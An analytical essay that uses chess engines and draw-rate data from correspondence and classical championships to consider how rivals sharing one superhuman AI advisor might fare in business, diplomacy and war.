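# When every competitor consults the same superhuman advisor: evidence from chess and what it suggests for business, diplomacy and war

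## What a shared superhuman advisor is, and why chess is the test case

A shared advisor is an AI system, or a set of near-identical ones, that all the rivals in a contest consult. In the simplest case, two rivals consult one advisor that judges their contest better than either of them can. Both may ask it anything, and each knows that the other is asking too. Two companies competing for the same customers could be in this position, and so could two governments in a border dispute. The advisor's effect on the contest is not obvious. Its advice might cancel out and leave the stronger side ahead as before, or the rivals might compete over whatever the advisor does not cover. Both could even end up worse off than if neither had it, which is one worry about monoculture, the state in which most decision makers in a field rely on the same system.

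Chess players have had such an advisor for about twenty years. An engine, a program that plays and evaluates a board game, now beats any human at chess, and the strongest one, Stockfish, is free to download. Millions of recorded games show how people played before and after they had this advisor. But chess is unusual in several ways that limit how much of this evidence applies to other contests.

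### Equal quality and identical content

Saying that two rivals have "the same advisor" can mean that they get equally good advice or that they get identical advice. Two copies of one program fit both meanings. Jacobs notes in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that anyone can feed the standard chess openings into the same software and get identical numerical evaluations.

Different programs can be equally good without agreeing. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) ranks engines at Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting position. The top five were Reckless, Stockfish, Torch, Lc0 and pawnocchio, and over 100 games the first would be expected to beat the fifth by only about 53 points to 47.

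If two competitors receive advice of equal quality but different content, neither can expect to out-calculate the other, but either may still get an idea the other has not seen. If the content is identical, each can look up what the other was told. They also share any blind spot in the program, so neither is likely to notice or exploit it.

In practice, quality and content are hard to separate, because developers borrow from rival engines. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) was Stockfish's main rival in engine tournaments for years. Stockfish's developers trained the networks of version 18 on more than 100 billion positions that Lc0 had evaluated, and for Stockfish 19 they used a strong Leela network to rescore all the hundreds of billions of training positions. Two players who deliberately choose rival engines may therefore get more similar advice than they expect.

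### How an engine reaches its advice

A chess engine combines a search with an evaluation, which is a numerical estimate of who stands better in a position and by how much. The traditional unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*). An evaluation of +0.50, or 50 centipawns, means White's advantage is worth about half a pawn.

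For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the Stockfish of 2016 did it. The program measured a long list of features φ of a position s, such as the pieces on each side, their mobility, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It multiplied each feature by a weight w and added up the results:

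v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

A sum like this is crude and goes badly wrong in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the engine plays out any pending captures before applying it. Most of the engine's strength comes from the search, which looks at what each side could do next and works backwards from the resulting positions.

Suppose White can choose between moves A and B. After B, Black's best reply leaves White at +0.1. After A, one reply leaves White at +2.0 and another at −1.5. The engine scores each move by Black's best reply, so it scores A at −1.5 and recommends B. Programmers call this rule minimax. It allows a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Once the engine has scored B at +0.1 and found the −1.5 reply to A, it can reject A without checking Black's other replies, because they can't raise A's score. Skipping such replies across millions of positions lets the engine look much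 further ahead than a person can.

Minimax advice is based on the position and ignores who the opponent is. Move A might work better in practice against a tired opponent who would overlook the −1.5 reply, but the engine's output wouldn't show it. The engine's top move also doesn't reliably predict what a person will play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how well Stockfish and Leela predicted moves in human games played online, and neither did well. Maia, a network of the same type as Leela that they trained on human games, did much better. Knowing the advisor's answer is therefore not enough to predict a rival's next move, unless the rival follows the advice.

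### How engines passed people

In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2. In May 1997 an improved version won the rematch 3.5–2.5. IBM's history of the machine, *Deep Blue*, gives its speed as 200 million positions a second. One narrow win over six games was weak evidence of who was stronger in general, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg date definitive superhuman play to 2005.

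These engines still depended on chess knowledge supplied by people. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, started from the rules alone. Its neural network takes in a position and returns probabilities for the next move and a forecast of the result. A search uses these outputs to explore the promising lines. The program plays itself repeatedly, and training adjusts the network so that its forecasts match the actual results and its move probabilities match the search's choices. AlphaZero examined only about 80 thousand positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, but lost none of the 100 games in their first match. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a fuller test in *AlphaZero*, in which the program won 155 of 1,000 games against the 2016 champion version of Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest.

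Stockfish's developers then also adopted neural networks. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, in August 2020 they added a small network that runs on ordinary processors and was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. It scored 63% against the handwritten evaluation in a test of 60,000 games. They removed the handwritten evaluation entirely in Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024. They say the current engines are stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, so a player doesn't need special equipment to have a superhuman advisor.

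Superhuman programs came later in Go than in chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that no scientist found successful handwritten rules for evaluating Go positions. Superhuman play required networks that learned, and the turning point came in 2016, when AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat Lee Sedol. Go players therefore went from having no useful advisor to having a superhuman one within a few years, which makes before-and-after comparisons sharper than in chess.

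AlphaZero also shows that advisors can reach the same conclusions without copying one another. During self-play it discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) were able to reconstruct many human chess concepts, at least partly, from inside the network, including components of Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation. On some measures, such as Stockfish's score for threats, the resemblance weakened as AlphaZero grew stronger. Still, good advisors will tend to find the same answers where a game has right ones.

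### What an Elo rating measures

The Elo rating is the standard measure of strength in chess. Only the difference between two players' ratings is meaningful. It predicts their scores, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. According to the official conversion table in the regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 0.76 per game, and one rated 400 points above should score about 0.92. For differences above 735 points, the table lists an expected score of 1 for the stronger player.

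After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is 10 for players who have reached 2400. A 2800 player has an expected score of 0.76 against a 2600 player, so the 2800 player loses 2.6 points by drawing (10 × (0.5 − 0.76) = −2.6).

An expected score of 0.76 could come from 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or from 52 wins and 48 draws, and the Elo rating does not distinguish between the two. Elo can also understate the difference in skill between players who nearly always draw, because their scores stay close to a half even if one understands far more than the other. Silver and colleagues remark that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess for this reason.

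Human and engine ratings need to be compared with care. Magnus Carlsen led the human list at 2840 in March 2026, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). Jacobs puts Stockfish at 3653. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, puts Stockfish 19 at 3905, and Banks puts version 18 at 4093 in one variant and 3829 in another. The engine ratings differ because engines earn them against other engines, on scales that each tester anchors separately. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, so that readers don't mistake it for the human one. The exact gap hardly matters here, because a human champion can expect to lose nearly every game against a top engine.

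### When players may consult the engine

Competitive chess comes in three forms, and they differ in how much of the advisor's help reaches the board.

In classical chess, players have hours to think. For a game to count towards ratings, FIDE requires at least two hours each if either player is rated 2400 or higher. FIDE's *Article 11* forbids any notes, advice or sources of information during play, and a player found carrying an unapproved device normally loses the game. Before the game, players are free to use an engine to work out opening moves, which they then memorise. Once they run out of memorised moves, they must choose the rest without the engine's help.

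Correspondence chess gives players days for each move, typically 50 days for every ten moves. Under the rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF, 2026), players must decide their own moves but may first consult engines, databases and books. They may not consult another person, except a teammate. Since January 2026 the rules have also explicitly required any event the federation rates to allow computers. This is the closest any sport comes to the case of the two rivals, because both players have the advisor from the first move to the last and know from the rules that the other has it too.

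In engine-against-engine chess, the advisor makes the moves itself, with no human player involved. The main event is the Top Chess Engine Championship, or TCEC. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* gives the score of the 100-game final of early 2026 as 59–41. People still influence the starting positions. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) records that Jeroen Noomen chose the openings for that season's final and that the engines had almost no freedom to vary them. The draw rate in such a match therefore depends partly on the choice of openings.

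Comparing these forms of chess is a little like running an experiment in which players get increasing amounts of engine help. The experiment isn't controlled, because the players, time limits and openings also change.

### What makes chess a clean test, and an unusual one

Chess is zero-sum because the two players' scores always add up to one point, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Good advice to one player can therefore only hurt the other. In a general-sum contest both sides can gain or both can lose, so one side may benefit when its rival gets good advice, for example because the rival avoids a blunder that would have hurt everyone.

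In chess, both players see the whole board. In such a game there is always a best move that stays best even if the opponent knows it is coming, so in principle a player loses nothing by following an advisor that the opponent can also consult. This is not true of games with hidden information. A poker player who always takes the advised option reveals their cards, so the best plan is often to choose among options at random with set probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy.

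Chess has fixed rules and objective results. Researchers can judge a whole career by its results and a single move by the engine's evaluation. They also have plenty of data, since people played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, with every move recorded. Chess games can also end in a draw, so two well-advised players can both avoid losing. Silver and colleagues note the common belief that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

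Business lacks most of these features. Rivals can all profit from a growing market or all lose money in a price war, and they hide their costs and plans. Laws and competitors change midway, and profit arrives late and reflects both skill and luck. Diplomacy is general-sum almost by definition, because both sides may prefer a deal to none. It also depends on private knowledge of what each side would accept, and there is no agreed way to score the outcome. War involves hidden forces, deception and rules that a side can break, and its stalemates do both sides great harm, whereas a drawn game of chess gives each player half a point.

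The properties that make chess easy to study also made a superhuman chess advisor possible. AlphaZero could learn by playing millions of games against itself because the rules never changed and every game ended in a result no one could dispute. Companies and foreign ministries have no equivalent way to practice. The chess record is therefore good evidence of what rivals do once they share a superhuman advisor, but we can't infer much from it about how soon anyone will build one for strategy.

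As of late 2026, AI systems outperform the best people at a growing number of skills where someone can check the answer or count the score. Strategy as a whole has no agreed measure, because nobody can replay a merger or a ceasefire negotiation a thousand times from the same starting point, swap the sides and calculate a rating. Some executives and officials may already be getting advice that is better than their own judgement, but they have no equivalent of chess's Elo ratings to check this, and two rivals have no simple way to tell whether their advisors are equally good.

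## Why accurate advice on both sides produces draws

Two players who both follow a strong engine will usually draw. Chess appears to be a draw with best play, meaning neither side can win unless the other makes a mistake. Nobody has proved this, and *The future of chess* (2023), a note in a computer-games journal, lists it as an open question, but the results of well-advised players are strong evidence for it.

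The mistake also has to be big enough to turn a drawn position into a lost one. Chess has a wide draw margin, so a player can fall well short of the best moves and still draw. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes an ending in which White is a pawn ahead but can't win because Black can blockade the dark squares. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, gives a more general measure in Kaan's 2022 forum thread, *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*. He says that on Stockfish's scale, +1.00 now means White has a 50% chance of winning. So when an engine rates one side a few tenths of a pawn better, a draw can still be the most likely result.

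Accurate advice on both sides can produce draws only in contests whose rules allow them. In Go, White usually receives compensation for moving second that includes half a point, so ties can't happen and one of two perfect players would still lose.

### A simple model

The following model is a simplification, meant only as an illustration. Call a mistake a losing error if it turns a drawn position into a lost one. Suppose each player makes a losing error with probability e per game, independently of the other. If exactly one player errs, the other wins. If neither errs, or if both do and the errors cancel out, the game is a draw. The share of games with a winner is then:

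decisive share = 2e(1 − e)

Even imperfect advice can make winners rare. If each player independently makes a losing error in 30% of games, and a game has a winner only when exactly one player errs, then 42% of games have a winner. That share falls to 9.5% when the error rate is 5%, and to about 2% when it is 1%.

The formula assumes that the opponent notices every losing error and takes advantage of it. With a shared advisor this is doubtful, because the players also share its blind spots. If the opponent's advisor misses the same error with probability c, the formula becomes:

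decisive share = 2e(1 − e)(1 − c)

When e is 5% and c is one half, the share of decisive games falls from 9.5% to about 4.8%. A shared blind spot therefore also produces draws, and from the result alone these look the same as draws between players who made no mistakes.

The model only works when losing errors are rare. The first formula can never give more than 50%, but human players without engines have exceeded that. When both sides make several losing errors in a game, the player who makes the last one often loses, so the errors don't simply cancel out.

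### Correspondence chess, where engines help with every move

Correspondence players may consult an engine before each move, so their games are the best test of the model. The Correspondence Chess League of America has published the results of the first 32 ICCF world championship finals. The two most recent finals are covered by the annual *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025, 2026), written by the official in charge of the event. The table pools the first 25 finals in groups of five and gives percentages calculated from game counts.

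| Final | Years of play | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1950–1968 | 444 | 156 | 35.1% |
| 6–10 | 1968–1984 | 615 | 240 | 39.0% |
| 11–15 | 1981–2002 | 562 | 240 | 42.7% |
| 16–20 | 1999–2011 | 560 | 338 | 60.4% |
| 21–25 | 2005–2013 | 633 | 429 | 67.8% |
| 26 | 2010–2015 | 136 | 112 | 82.4% |
| 27 | 2011–2014 | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 28 | 2013–2017 | 136 | 116 | 85.3% |
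| 29 | 2015–2018 | 136 | 123 | 90.4% |
| 30 | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31 | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32 | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33 | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |
| 34 | since 2024 | 54% of 105 finished by August 2026 | all so far | 100% so far |

The draw rate rose slowly, from 35% to 43%, over about half a century before engines were much use, so engines can't explain the whole trend. It then jumped to 60% in the finals that began between 1999 and 2004, as engines were overtaking people, and it has stayed above 80% since the 26th final.

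Black won 26% of the games in the first five finals, but only 18 of 680 (2.6%) in the 26th to 30th finals, while White won 64. We would expect this if there is a draw margin. White starts slightly closer to winning because it moves first, so it takes a smaller error for Black to lose than for White.

In the 32nd final, 17 of the 136 games had a winner, but one player, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of those. Without his 16 games, 116 of the remaining 120 were draws. In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a thread on the US Chess forum, a member ran a couple of Bock's lost games through Stockfish and found that the final positions were even, so he may have given up the games for reasons unrelated to the positions.

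Four of the 120 games were decisive, or 3.3%. If opponents catch every losing error, e is about 1.7% in the model, which is close to perfect play. If they miss nine losing errors in ten, the same result fits an e of about 21%, so we can't infer from the draw rate alone how close to perfect the play was.

No one won a game in the 33rd final by playing better chess. Uski (2023), in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, reported that the players had drawn all 55 games finished by late November 2023. On 7 December Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died, and his opponents received wins in his unfinished games. The final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins, and Tani confirms that all 10 wins resulted from Dronov's death. The other 16 players drew all 120 games among themselves.

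The ten players whose games against Dronov were unfinished when he died therefore shared the world title, and the six who had already drawn with him missed out. The rules have since changed, and under those in force since January 2026, ICCF adjudicators normally decide a dead player's unfinished games in an individual event.

Dronov's case was extreme, but other events have also produced winners by accident. Harvey Williamson wrote in Uski's thread that one player in the European Championship final, which Williamson was then playing in, had run out of time in most of his games. This gave many opponents a win, but Williamson had already drawn with him.

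The 34th final started with 15 players because the organisers couldn't find 17 who were both qualified and willing. By 23 August 2026 every finished game was a draw, and Tani could only hope for 17 players in the next final, in 2027. Correspondence chess as a whole isn't dying, though, as entries for the championship preliminaries rose 23% in 2026, from 180 players to 221. Draws are less of a problem at that level because lower-rated players win and lose far more of their games.

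### The champion's account

Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. For comparison, he recalls that Hans Berliner won the 5th final with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. He says the engines on sale then were too weak to matter much.

He gives several reasons for the change. Most players can now afford a powerful desktop computer. They can look up every game an opponent has played, and online services store other users' engine analysis of the same openings. Endgame tablebases give the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces. Until a few years ago, he could win by out-researching an opponent and finding strong moves that engines undervalued. He says that engines with neural networks have made this almost impossible.

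Edwards also ran his old games through the new engines and found serious errors in almost all of them, including many he had won and was proud of. This is direct evidence that players used to make more errors than they realised. A stronger engine might also find errors in current draws where today's engines find none.

His game against Sergey Osipov in the final shows what trying to win now involves. Edwards chose an opening that lets White move pieces around for a long time behind a fixed wall of pawns. He hoped to induce Black to push the b-pawn all the way to b3, and then to attack on the other side of the board. By move 71 the pawn had reached b5. He believed he could force it further, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

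Edwards is our only source for the claim that the original plan would have worked. Even on his account, the winning attempt relied on looking further ahead than the engine could, and it failed because of a rule that limits how long a player may manoeuvre.

### Do the draws only show that the players are equal?

Equal strength alone doesn't explain why the finalists' games end in draws. It predicts a level score, but two players who win ten games each also have a level score. The leading correspondence players of the early 1950s were presumably fairly well matched, yet they drew only 26% of their games in the first final.

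Engine matches allow a cleaner test, because the tester can control how unequal the sides are. In 2021 the computer-chess site rebel13.nl played each of 11 engines against a copy of itself, giving one side twice as much time per move. With one second per move against two, Stockfish 14 drew 84% of its games, while Fruit 2.1, roughly a thousand rating points weaker, drew 39%.

Some of this gap arises because weak engines gain more from extra time, so their matches were more one-sided. But it is possible to compare matches that were about equally one-sided:

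| Match | Score of the side with more time | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Zevra 2.4, 4 seconds against 2 | 63.6% | 44.0% |
| Stockfish 14, 16 seconds against 2 | 61.4% | 74.8% |

The mismatch was similar, but the much more accurate engine drew far more often. So accuracy increases draws separately from equality.

The same tests also matched unequal advisors. Stockfish with two seconds lost about 13% of its games against Stockfish with four seconds and about 24% against Stockfish with 16, as calculated from the scores and draw rates. A better-informed opponent punishes more errors, probably including some that a near-equal would miss. Two copies of the same program with different amounts of time therefore don't share all their blind spots.

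Extra time helps less when both sides already have plenty. Stockfish scored 55.1% with four seconds against two, but only 53.4% with 16 seconds against eight, and 89% of the games in the longer match were draws. Correspondence players have days for each move, so better hardware probably helps them very little. In the thread on the 33rd final, Uski wrote that Tansel Turgut appeared to be using a machine that could run 256 processes at once. Turgut drew all his games except the one against Dronov.

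A better program can also draw most of its games. AlphaZero was clearly stronger than Stockfish in their 1,000-game match, yet more than four-fifths of the games were draws. Stockfish's moves were often worse than AlphaZero's, but not by enough to lose. In a contest with a wide draw margin, a rival with a somewhat worse advisor can often draw if it follows the advice.

### Starting the game closer to a loss

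According to rebel13.nl, top engines often draw 80–90% of their games when they start from balanced openings. At that rate, testers need a very large number of games to find out which of two closely matched engines is stronger.

The organisers of TCEC, the main engine championship, reduce draws by imposing unbalanced openings. These give one side, usually White, enough of an advantage that a small error by the other side is enough to lose. For fairness, the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* gives a draw rate of 47% for that season's final, and *Season 28 premier division statistics* (2025) gives 59.4% for the top division of the following season.

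These engines are at least as accurate as the ones in the 2021 tests, so the drop in draws comes mostly from the openings. But a decisive game in this format doesn't always show which engine is stronger. If the opening is too unbalanced, each engine wins with White and the pair of games ends 1–1. The organisers need openings in which a very good engine can barely draw with Black and a slightly weaker one loses.

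### The ICCF's attempts to find a winner

The ICCF can't make its players' engines less accurate, and it has been worried about draws since at least about 2010, when "Draws in Modern CC" was on the agenda of one of its congresses. The ICCF's newer rating system estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately and takes into account that strong players draw more often (ICCF, 2025). This makes the ratings more realistic but doesn't decide who has won a tournament.

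In 2024 the federation's congress approved a tie-break that rewards players for predicting their opponents' moves. The proposal, ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* (2024), says that draws often make it impossible to rank the players in a tournament, and that the new tie-break would restore a human factor that computers had removed. The Janko Bohak Memorial was one event that adopted it. ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* rules for that event require each player, from move 11 to move 40, to enter at least one conditional move, which consists of the opponent's expected move and a reply to it. *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress; 2025* (Lockwood, 2025) confirms that organisers can now use the system on the federation's server.

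This tie-break should change how people play. A rival with the same engine can easily predict a player who always chooses the engine's first suggestion. When several moves keep the draw, a player now has a reason to choose a less obvious one. The tie-break therefore rewards knowledge of the opponent, which the engine doesn't supply, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to win the game itself.

Another trial gives different scores to different kinds of draws. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) announced a tournament of 13 strong players and 78 games, starting on 15 November 2025, to test a tie-break system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. Nickel says that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are draws. Rutar and a reader explain in the comments that a win is worth 5–0, a draw in which one side finishes with more material 3–1, and an equal draw 2–2. Rutar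 expects White to play more ambitiously, since an equal draw becomes a success for Black. The reader expects the opposite, because players will avoid sacrificing material if even a sound sacrifice may lose them points.

The ICCF has also borrowed the TCEC method. In November 2025 Williamson was playing in a high-level correspondence event with imposed openings. In another forum thread, Uski's *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), he wrote that it was nice to play in a tournament where 99% of games wouldn't be draws. Of the three trials, only this one is meant to produce more wins by making errors more likely to lose the game.

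Shuffling the starting position is less promising. It makes memorised openings useless, but correspondence players can still ask an engine about every move. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports on a seven-player final in this form of chess, which ended in June 2026. The organisers added a tie-break to the usual ones, ranking the lower-rated player higher.

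Players have suggested many other rule changes, including penalties for repeating a position and extra points for stalemating the opponent. Kaufman supports some of these, but he warned in Kaan's thread that even a tenfold increase in decisive correspondence games might still leave them a tiny percentage of the total. For example, if one game in 500 has a winner now, a tenfold increase would raise that to only 2%.

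The most reliable solution is to abolish the draw. A smaller correspondence server has tried a version in which a draw counts as a win for Black, but Black may not castle kingside. Kaufman says this seemed almost perfectly balanced when he and his colleagues first tested it, but stronger engines later showed an advantage for White. He suggested also barring White from castling queenside, which made the chances too close to call. Organisers who abolish draws may have to keep adjusting the rules as engines improve.

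## Draw rates when engines are consulted only before the game

Classical chess players may use engines only before a game, and a good share of their games still have a winner. In the world championship matches played since 2004, about when engines overtook people, three games in ten have had a winner. That is close to the share in the 1970s and 1980s, when engines were too weak to help a world champion.

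### World championship matches since 1886

Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that experts agreed a properly played game "ought to be a draw". Yet 15 of the 20 games in his own 1886 title match had a winner (The Spectator, *Lengthy Correspondence*, 2022). The table pools results from the title matches since then, following the line of champions that began with Steinitz. It omits the rival titles of 1993–2006 and any games the players did not contest.

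| Period | Matches | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–1897 | 6 | 115 | 29 | 25.2% |
| 1907–1937 | 10 | 206 | 106 | 51.5% |
| 1951–1969 | 9 | 204 | 112 | 54.9% |
| 1972–1990 | 8 | 214 | 146 | 68.2% |
| 1993–2000 | 3 | 53 | 39 | 73.6% |
| 2004–2018 | 9 | 105 | 76 | 72.4% |
| 2021–2026 (first ten games of the 2026 match) | 4 | 49 | 32 | 65.3% |

Most of the rise in draws came before engines were useful to a champion. From 2004 onwards, 70% of games were drawn, compared with 68% in 1972–1990. With samples of this size, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

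The 1984 match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov inflates the earlier figure. It was to end only when one of them had won six games, and the organisers stopped it after 48 games, 40 of them draws. Without that match, the share of draws for 1972–1990 falls to 64%. The difference from the engine era is then six percentage points, which could still be due to chance.

### Larger samples of games

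Title matches are few, so several people have looked at larger collections. *A data-driven exploration of the evolution of chess* (Olson, 2014) analyzes more than 650,000 tournament games. One game in ten was a draw in 1850 and one in three in 2013, with a small dip after 1980 that Olson thought might be noise. In this collection, the rise had stopped by the time engines arrived. *Chessgames Statistics* reports a similar share of draws, 34.8% of 1.74 million classical games.

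Most of those games involve players well below the top. In an article for the chess software company ChessBase, Qiyu Zhou counted about 78,000 games in which both players were rated 2600 or more. Pooling her yearly figures by decade gives a draw rate of 64% for 1971–1980 and 60% for 1981–1990. After that the rate stays between 51% and 54% up to August 2017, and her regression line from 1990 onwards is nearly flat.

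Her data have two weaknesses. Every yearly count of games and draws up to 1997 is even, which suggests that the database holds each of those games twice. This wouldn't affect the percentages, but the early samples would be half as large as reported. She also didn't separate classical games from rapid and blitz, in which players have minutes instead of hours and make more mistakes. The growth of fast chess could therefore hide a rise in classical draws.

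In *Sonas: what exactly is the problem of draws* (2011), the statistician Jeff Sonas found that about 65% of games between the world's top 20 players were draws in the early 1980s, barely 50% in the early 1990s, 60% around 2000 and 62% in 2011. The initial fall involved no engines, so swings of this size evidently have other causes. The similar rise that followed may therefore not be an engine effect, even though it came as engines entered preparation.

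Sonas also counted draws of fewer than 25 moves separately. In the early 1980s these short draws, many of them hardly contested, made up almost 30% of elite games. By 2011 they made up barely 10%. Among the remaining games, the draw rate rose from roughly 50% to 58% over the same period. So hard-fought draws may have become more common even though the overall draw rate barely changed. This is better evidence for an engine effect than any of the overall rates, though we would see the same rise if players had improved for other reasons.

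The clearest upward trend in draws is among the top players. In *Is Classical Chess Dead From Draws?*, the blogger SmarterChess analyzed all 2,096 classical games from 2008 to November 2018 in which both players were rated at least 2750. A logistic regression showed that the probability of a draw increased over the years (p = 0.00006). If there were no real trend, a result this strong would occur about six times in 100,000. The increase was still significant after adjusting for the players' average rating and the difference between their ratings.

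That p-value probably overstates the evidence. The test treats the games as independent, but a small group of players meets repeatedly, often in the same few openings. Engines were also already superhuman in 2008, so the study can only compare years with good engines to years with better ones.

### Twelve draws in 2018, and what followed

In 2018 Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve classical games of their world championship match, the first time every classical game in a championship match had been drawn. Carlsen kept the title by winning the rapid tie-break 3–0.

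They certainly played accurately. Anbarci and Ismail, in *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2024), ran the games of every tied title match through Stockfish 16. For each move they took the evaluation of the engine's best move minus the evaluation of the move played, and added up these losses over the game. The result is the number of pawns' worth of advantage that a player gave away. Dividing their totals by the number of games gives the following averages for some of the matches:

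| Match | Games | Pawns lost per player per game |
|---|---|---|
| Botvinnik–Smyslov, 1954 | 24 | 4.9 |
| Kasparov–Karpov, 1987 | 24 | 3.8 |
| Anand–Gelfand, 2012 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Karjakin–Carlsen, 2016 | 12 | 3.4 |
| Carlsen–Caruana, 2018 | 12 | 2.3 |

Without useful engines, Kasparov and Karpov played nearly as accurately in 1987 as Anand and Gelfand did with engines 25 years later. Only the 2018 match was clearly more accurate than the rest. The measure is rough, because longer games leave more room for errors and a single wild game can dominate a total. In the tied match of 2006, for example, one player's total was 41 pawns and the other's was 230.

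Twelve draws in a row also took some luck. According to *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, a post on the free chess site Lichess, equally matched players rated 2750 have drawn about 67% of their classical games over the past ten years. If each game independently had that chance of a draw, twelve straight draws would happen about once in 120 matches. Either these two players were more likely than that to draw, or the 2018 result was a rare coincidence.

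The next three matches had lower draw rates. In 2021 Carlsen drew his first five games with Ian Nepomniachtchi and then won four of the next six, so 7 of the 11 games were draws. Nepomniachtchi and Ding Liren drew 8 of 14 in 2023, and Ding and Gukesh Dommaraju drew 9 of 14 in 2024. Stockfish had adopted its neural network in 2020, so the draw rate in title matches fell just after the engine improved sharply. Three matches are too few to establish a trend, but they don't fit a simple rule that better engines produce more draws.

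Gukesh won the 2024 match and became champion because Ding made a mistake that no engine would have made. The score was level going into the last game, and Ding was defending a drawn ending. Shahade (2026) describes in *The Masterpiece and the Mistake* how Ding offered to exchange rooks on move 55, which let Gukesh exchange the bishops too and reach a won ending with only kings and pawns.

### Gukesh against Sindarov, 2026

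Gukesh is defending his title in Geneva against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, over 14 games. Eight of the first ten were draws. Sindarov won games 5 and 6, and ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026) reports that he leads by two points with four games left. Both players spent months preparing with engines. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) explains that players prepare a huge number of variations in depth, knowing that they will never play most of them.

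Unaided play decided game 5. Sindarov chose a quiet opening that few consider White's best try for an advantage. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 5* (2026) found no hint of deep preparation on either side, and by move 11 the players were on unfamiliar ground. Gukesh spent 25 minutes on his tenth move, and Sindarov spent about as long on his reply. The position was equal for most of the game, but Gukesh ran short of time. On move 31 he offered a queen trade that left him with a losing rook ending. He said afterwards that he had missed a sequence starting with a rook check three moves later. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026) called the trade the first major mistake of the match.

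The opening surprise contributed to the result by using up Gukesh's time, but the decisive error came roughly twenty moves after the last move the players could have memorised.

Game 6 is harder to classify. Sindarov, with Black, played a line of the Sicilian Defence that no one had used in a title match for almost 70 years, and Shahade judged that he had prepared it extremely well. Gukesh answered with a rare seventh move, then thought for almost 24 minutes after Black's tenth. On move 13 Sindarov gave up a rook for a knight. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) describes this as sound, although he had a safer alternative.

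Preparation gave Sindarov a good position and made Gukesh use up time on the clock. Sindarov then miscalculated a long variation, and his 16th move let Gukesh equalise. Both could then have repeated moves for a draw. Sindarov played on, and Gukesh, very short of time, made a serious mistake on move 21 and a losing one on move 23. He resigned two moves later. We can't simply credit the preparation for the win, because the players made the deciding errors on their own.

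The draws in this match weren't all accurate either. In game 10 Gukesh played a new move on move 8, and Sindarov soon chose an unusual reply that looked designed to take Gukesh out of his preparation. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026), Gukesh then missed a chance on move 25 for his largest advantage of the match. Sindarov later stood slightly better but couldn't use the advantage. So in some human draws both players miss chances that correspondence players would probably have found with an engine.

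### Other causes of draws

Anyone who wants to credit engines with the draws in classical chess has to allow for several other changes.

Players have become stronger, and *The Spectator* says wins were scarce in Carlsen's title matches because modern players make far fewer mistakes. According to Lichess, equally matched players in the last ten years drew about 60% of their games at a rating of 2600 and 67% at 2750. But greater strength isn't a cause separate from engines if players got stronger by training with them. Better coaching, bigger databases and more professional players would also have reduced errors, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

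Opponents may also have become more evenly matched. In the same data, players rated 100 points above their opponents draw about a quarter fewer games when they have White than they would against an equal, but hardly any fewer when they have Black. Averaged over both colours, a 100-point gap between top players lowers the draw rate from 67% to about 59%, a drop as large as most of the changes over time that people attribute to engines.

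Anbarci and Ismail report that 11% of title matches ended in ties before 2000 and about 38% afterwards. Modern matches are shorter, which explains some of the increase, because shorter matches end in ties more often. Two equal players who draw 70% of their games would tie 15% of 24-game matches and 21% of 12-game matches. That difference is too small to explain most of the increase, which may also reflect rivals getting closer.

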